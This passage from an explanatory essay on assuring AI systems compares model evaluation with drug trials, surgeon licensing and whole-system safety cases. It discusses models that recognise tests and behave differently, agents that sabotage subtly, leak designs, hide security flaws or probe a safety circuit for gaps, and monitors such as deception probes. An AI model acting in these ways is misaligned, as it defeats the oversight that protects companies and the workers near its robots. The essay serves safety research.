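| People can count the failures | Doctors record deaths, symptoms and blood tests | True of wrong answers that someone can check, but not of subtle sabotage |
| The product cannot react to the trial | A tablet has no information about the trial | A model may recognise a test and behave differently |
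| Early failures do limited damage | A side effect harms one patient at a time | True of most mistakes, but not of a catastrophe |

Patients in drug trials often feel better because they expect to, so investigators hide who received the drug and who received a dummy pill. Testers of a language model would have to prevent the model itself from detecting the test, which is difficult. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 position paper, cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from those of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

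Trials miss rare harms, so it matters whether the damage from those harms is limited. Suppose a new drug kills one patient in 20,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has an 86% chance of recording no deaths from it. Regulators can accept this because they can withdraw the drug after the first few deaths among later patients. A company cannot rely on withdrawing a model in the same way if its first few failures could be catastrophic.

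Drug regulators also know a good deal about mechanisms, even when they cannot explain why a drug works. Chemists know what is in the tablet, and researchers measure how long it stays in the body and test it on animals before people take it. Seth and Sankarapu similarly argue that physics or chemistry limits what medical devices and aircraft can do. Researchers testing lithium do not have to check for actions that learned software may be able to take, such as sending emails or cooperating with other copies of itself.

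The medical comparison therefore supports relying on behavioural evidence when a model has a narrow use and its failures are visible and recoverable, such as drafting letters for a doctor to check. It gives little support to a claim that an agent with wide access to a company's computers will never sabotage the company.

### Licensing a surgeon

*The Open-Box Fallacy* compares AI with surgeons. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how the surgeon's brain makes each decision, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of results, legal liability and the power to withdraw permission. The paper accepts that internal evidence can reveal faults that tests miss. The fallacy in its title is to treat such evidence as the deciding condition for using a system.

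One reason is that a model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks. In an experiment the paper cites, AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but on one complex problem those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer. Understanding the model would not settle which of these jobs it should do. The paper wants approval to cover one use at a time and to require six things:

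- a defined area of use
- outputs that someone independent can check
- monitoring after release
- a named person or organisation responsible for the system
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing approval

A system scores 1 or 0 on each of six conditions, and its lowest score decides the outcome, so good test results cannot make up for a missing safeguard. For example, a hospital cannot use a chatbot that meets five conditions but has no procedure for withdrawal, because its lowest score is 0 even though its average is 0.83.

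The paper is right that a fully understood model could still be a bad choice for a particular job. Its comparison with surgeons is weaker when the concern is deliberate deception. An examiner can assume that candidates are broadly similar to other people, and one dishonest surgeon can harm only a limited number of patients. Copies of a model share the same faults, and thousands can work at once. For models that can detect tests, the paper proposes a wider range of evaluators, but they will all be misled if the model detects every test.

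The requirement for independent checks offers better protection. If nobody can check an agent's work for subtle sabotage, the agent fails this requirement and the company should not use it there. Applied strictly, the requirement would lead to much the same result as Seth and Sankarapu's argument, and would demand more than many current users provide. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a planned study of performance after release.

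Another argument for putting behaviour first is that internal evidence depends on it. People trust a deception probe because it correctly identified responses they already knew to be deceptive. They trust activation patching because changing the activations changes what the model does. *The Open-Box Fallacy* describes a clinical experiment with a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's activations and how well the model's output dealt with them. Knowing what information is inside a model may therefore be of little help in predicting what the model will do.

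Internal methods need behavioural tests to validate them, but they may still add useful evidence. Once blind trials have measured how well an ultrasonic probe finds cracks, inspectors can use it on beams that nobody will cut open. A deception probe could be useful in the same way if it also worked on natural deception, but researchers have few confirmed cases of this.

### Assuring the whole system

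Bloomfield and Rushby would avoid much of this problem by making the safety case cover the whole system and relying on simple guards more than on the learned part.

Suppose a factory robot runs on code written by an AI agent. A separate circuit, which the agent cannot change, cuts the power if the arm moves too fast near a person. If the code commands an unsafe speed once in 100 shifts, and the circuit fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, the arm moves dangerously about once in a million shifts. Even if the code commanded an unsafe speed every shift, the arm would move dangerously only about once in 10,000 shifts. The factory therefore needs strong evidence about the circuit, which engineers can inspect and test, and very little about the agent.

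A circuit that stops a robot arm when it moves too fast is an effective safeguard because "too fast" is easy to define and measure, and stopping the arm is safe. But the estimate that the circuit fails once in 10,000 demands assumes that unsafe commands are not chosen to exploit its weak points. An agent that looked for a gap could make it fail far more often. The circuit also cannot stop the agent from leaking a customer's designs or hiding a security flaw in the robot's software. No simple guard can recognise every harmful program, so the company would need reviewers or other AI models, whose reliability is harder to establish.

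*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) describes a trial in which four participants spent 12 weeks developing a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp. The company wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work beside people. It required a very low risk of injury and losses below $10 million.

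They tried to build on DeepMind's scheming case for Gemini, but that case covered use inside Google and, as its reviewers read it, ruled out only much larger losses. It also relied partly on Google's oversight of its own systems, which customers do not get with the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply safety cases for their models as components, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. These would state the conditions of safe use, the known ways the models can fail, and test results that customers could use in their own cases.

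The participants made progress by widening the system to include monitoring of the AI's code, features to limit the damage if bad code reached a robot, and a way to shut affected systems down. They also changed the decision, so that RobotCorp would decide whether to pay for more work on these controls rather than whether to use the agent.

Serious doubts remained. The agent might act faster than people could respond, the safeguards might share a weakness, and there was no earlier experience to help estimate how well some controls would work. The participants had no evidence yet that the new controls were adequate. The trial therefore gives a plausible plan for a whole-system safety case, but the plan became feasible partly because nobody had to approve the agent.

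### Whose understanding counts

The person who approves a system may not understand the argument in its safety case, even if the argument is sound. Barrett and colleagues worry that this will become more common as companies rush and use AI to write their documents. They want the approver to write a short statement claiming to understand the matter well enough to decide, and to support the claim with evidence.

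The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for considering that decision rather than another. The decision-maker should be able to reason through each of these, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. For example, someone approving a crane should be able to say what would follow if inspectors found only half the cracks they were expected to find.

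Decision-makers also list what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. The person approving the crane does not need to know how the ultrasonic probe's electronics work if blind trials have measured the probe's detection rate. Not knowing whether the crane lifts heavier loads at night is a serious gap, because heavier loads make cracks grow faster.

Nobody can understand every part of a complicated system, so the method lets a decision-maker rely on others and explain why that trust is justified. A chief executive might rely on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each has an independent 90% chance of being right to trust the next, the chance that all three are right is only 73%.

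An executive responsible for a crane can ultimately rely on an engineer who can explain how a crack grows and why the inspection interval is short enough. The people who test a frontier model can explain the tests, but not how the weights produce most of its behaviour. An executive can reasonably rely on them about the test results, but often has nobody to rely on about the mechanism.

The explanation can be incomplete or only approximately true. The method uses an idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that a deliberately inaccurate model can improve understanding if it is "true enough" for its purpose. For example, the simple version of Paris's law ignores the shape of the beam, but engineers can still use it to plan inspections if they know how large the resulting error could be and leave enough margin.

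Safety cases for AI use simplifications too. DeepMind's case compared a scheming model with a dishonest employee. The comparison may be accurate enough for listing the computer systems an insider could damage. It is less suitable for deciding how quickly a monitor must respond, because an AI agent can produce far more work in an hour than a person. For this reason, the RobotCorp participants withdrew an assumption that the same oversight would work equally well on people and AI.

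People need some idea of how wrong such a comparison could be to judge whether it is true enough. Engineers can estimate the error in Paris's law by growing cracks in samples and checking their growth against the law's prediction. AI researchers could likewise use behaviour to test a simplified account of how a model works, without first explaining every weight. The account would be most useful if it made predictions that could turn out wrong, such as which changes to training would produce deception.

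Barrett and colleagues have not shown that their method leads to better decisions. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them. Writing the statements did make participants notice gaps in their knowledge, even after weeks of work on the case. Under their method, a gap that the decision depends on is a reason not to go ahead unless someone fills it or gives a good reason to trust another person's judgement.
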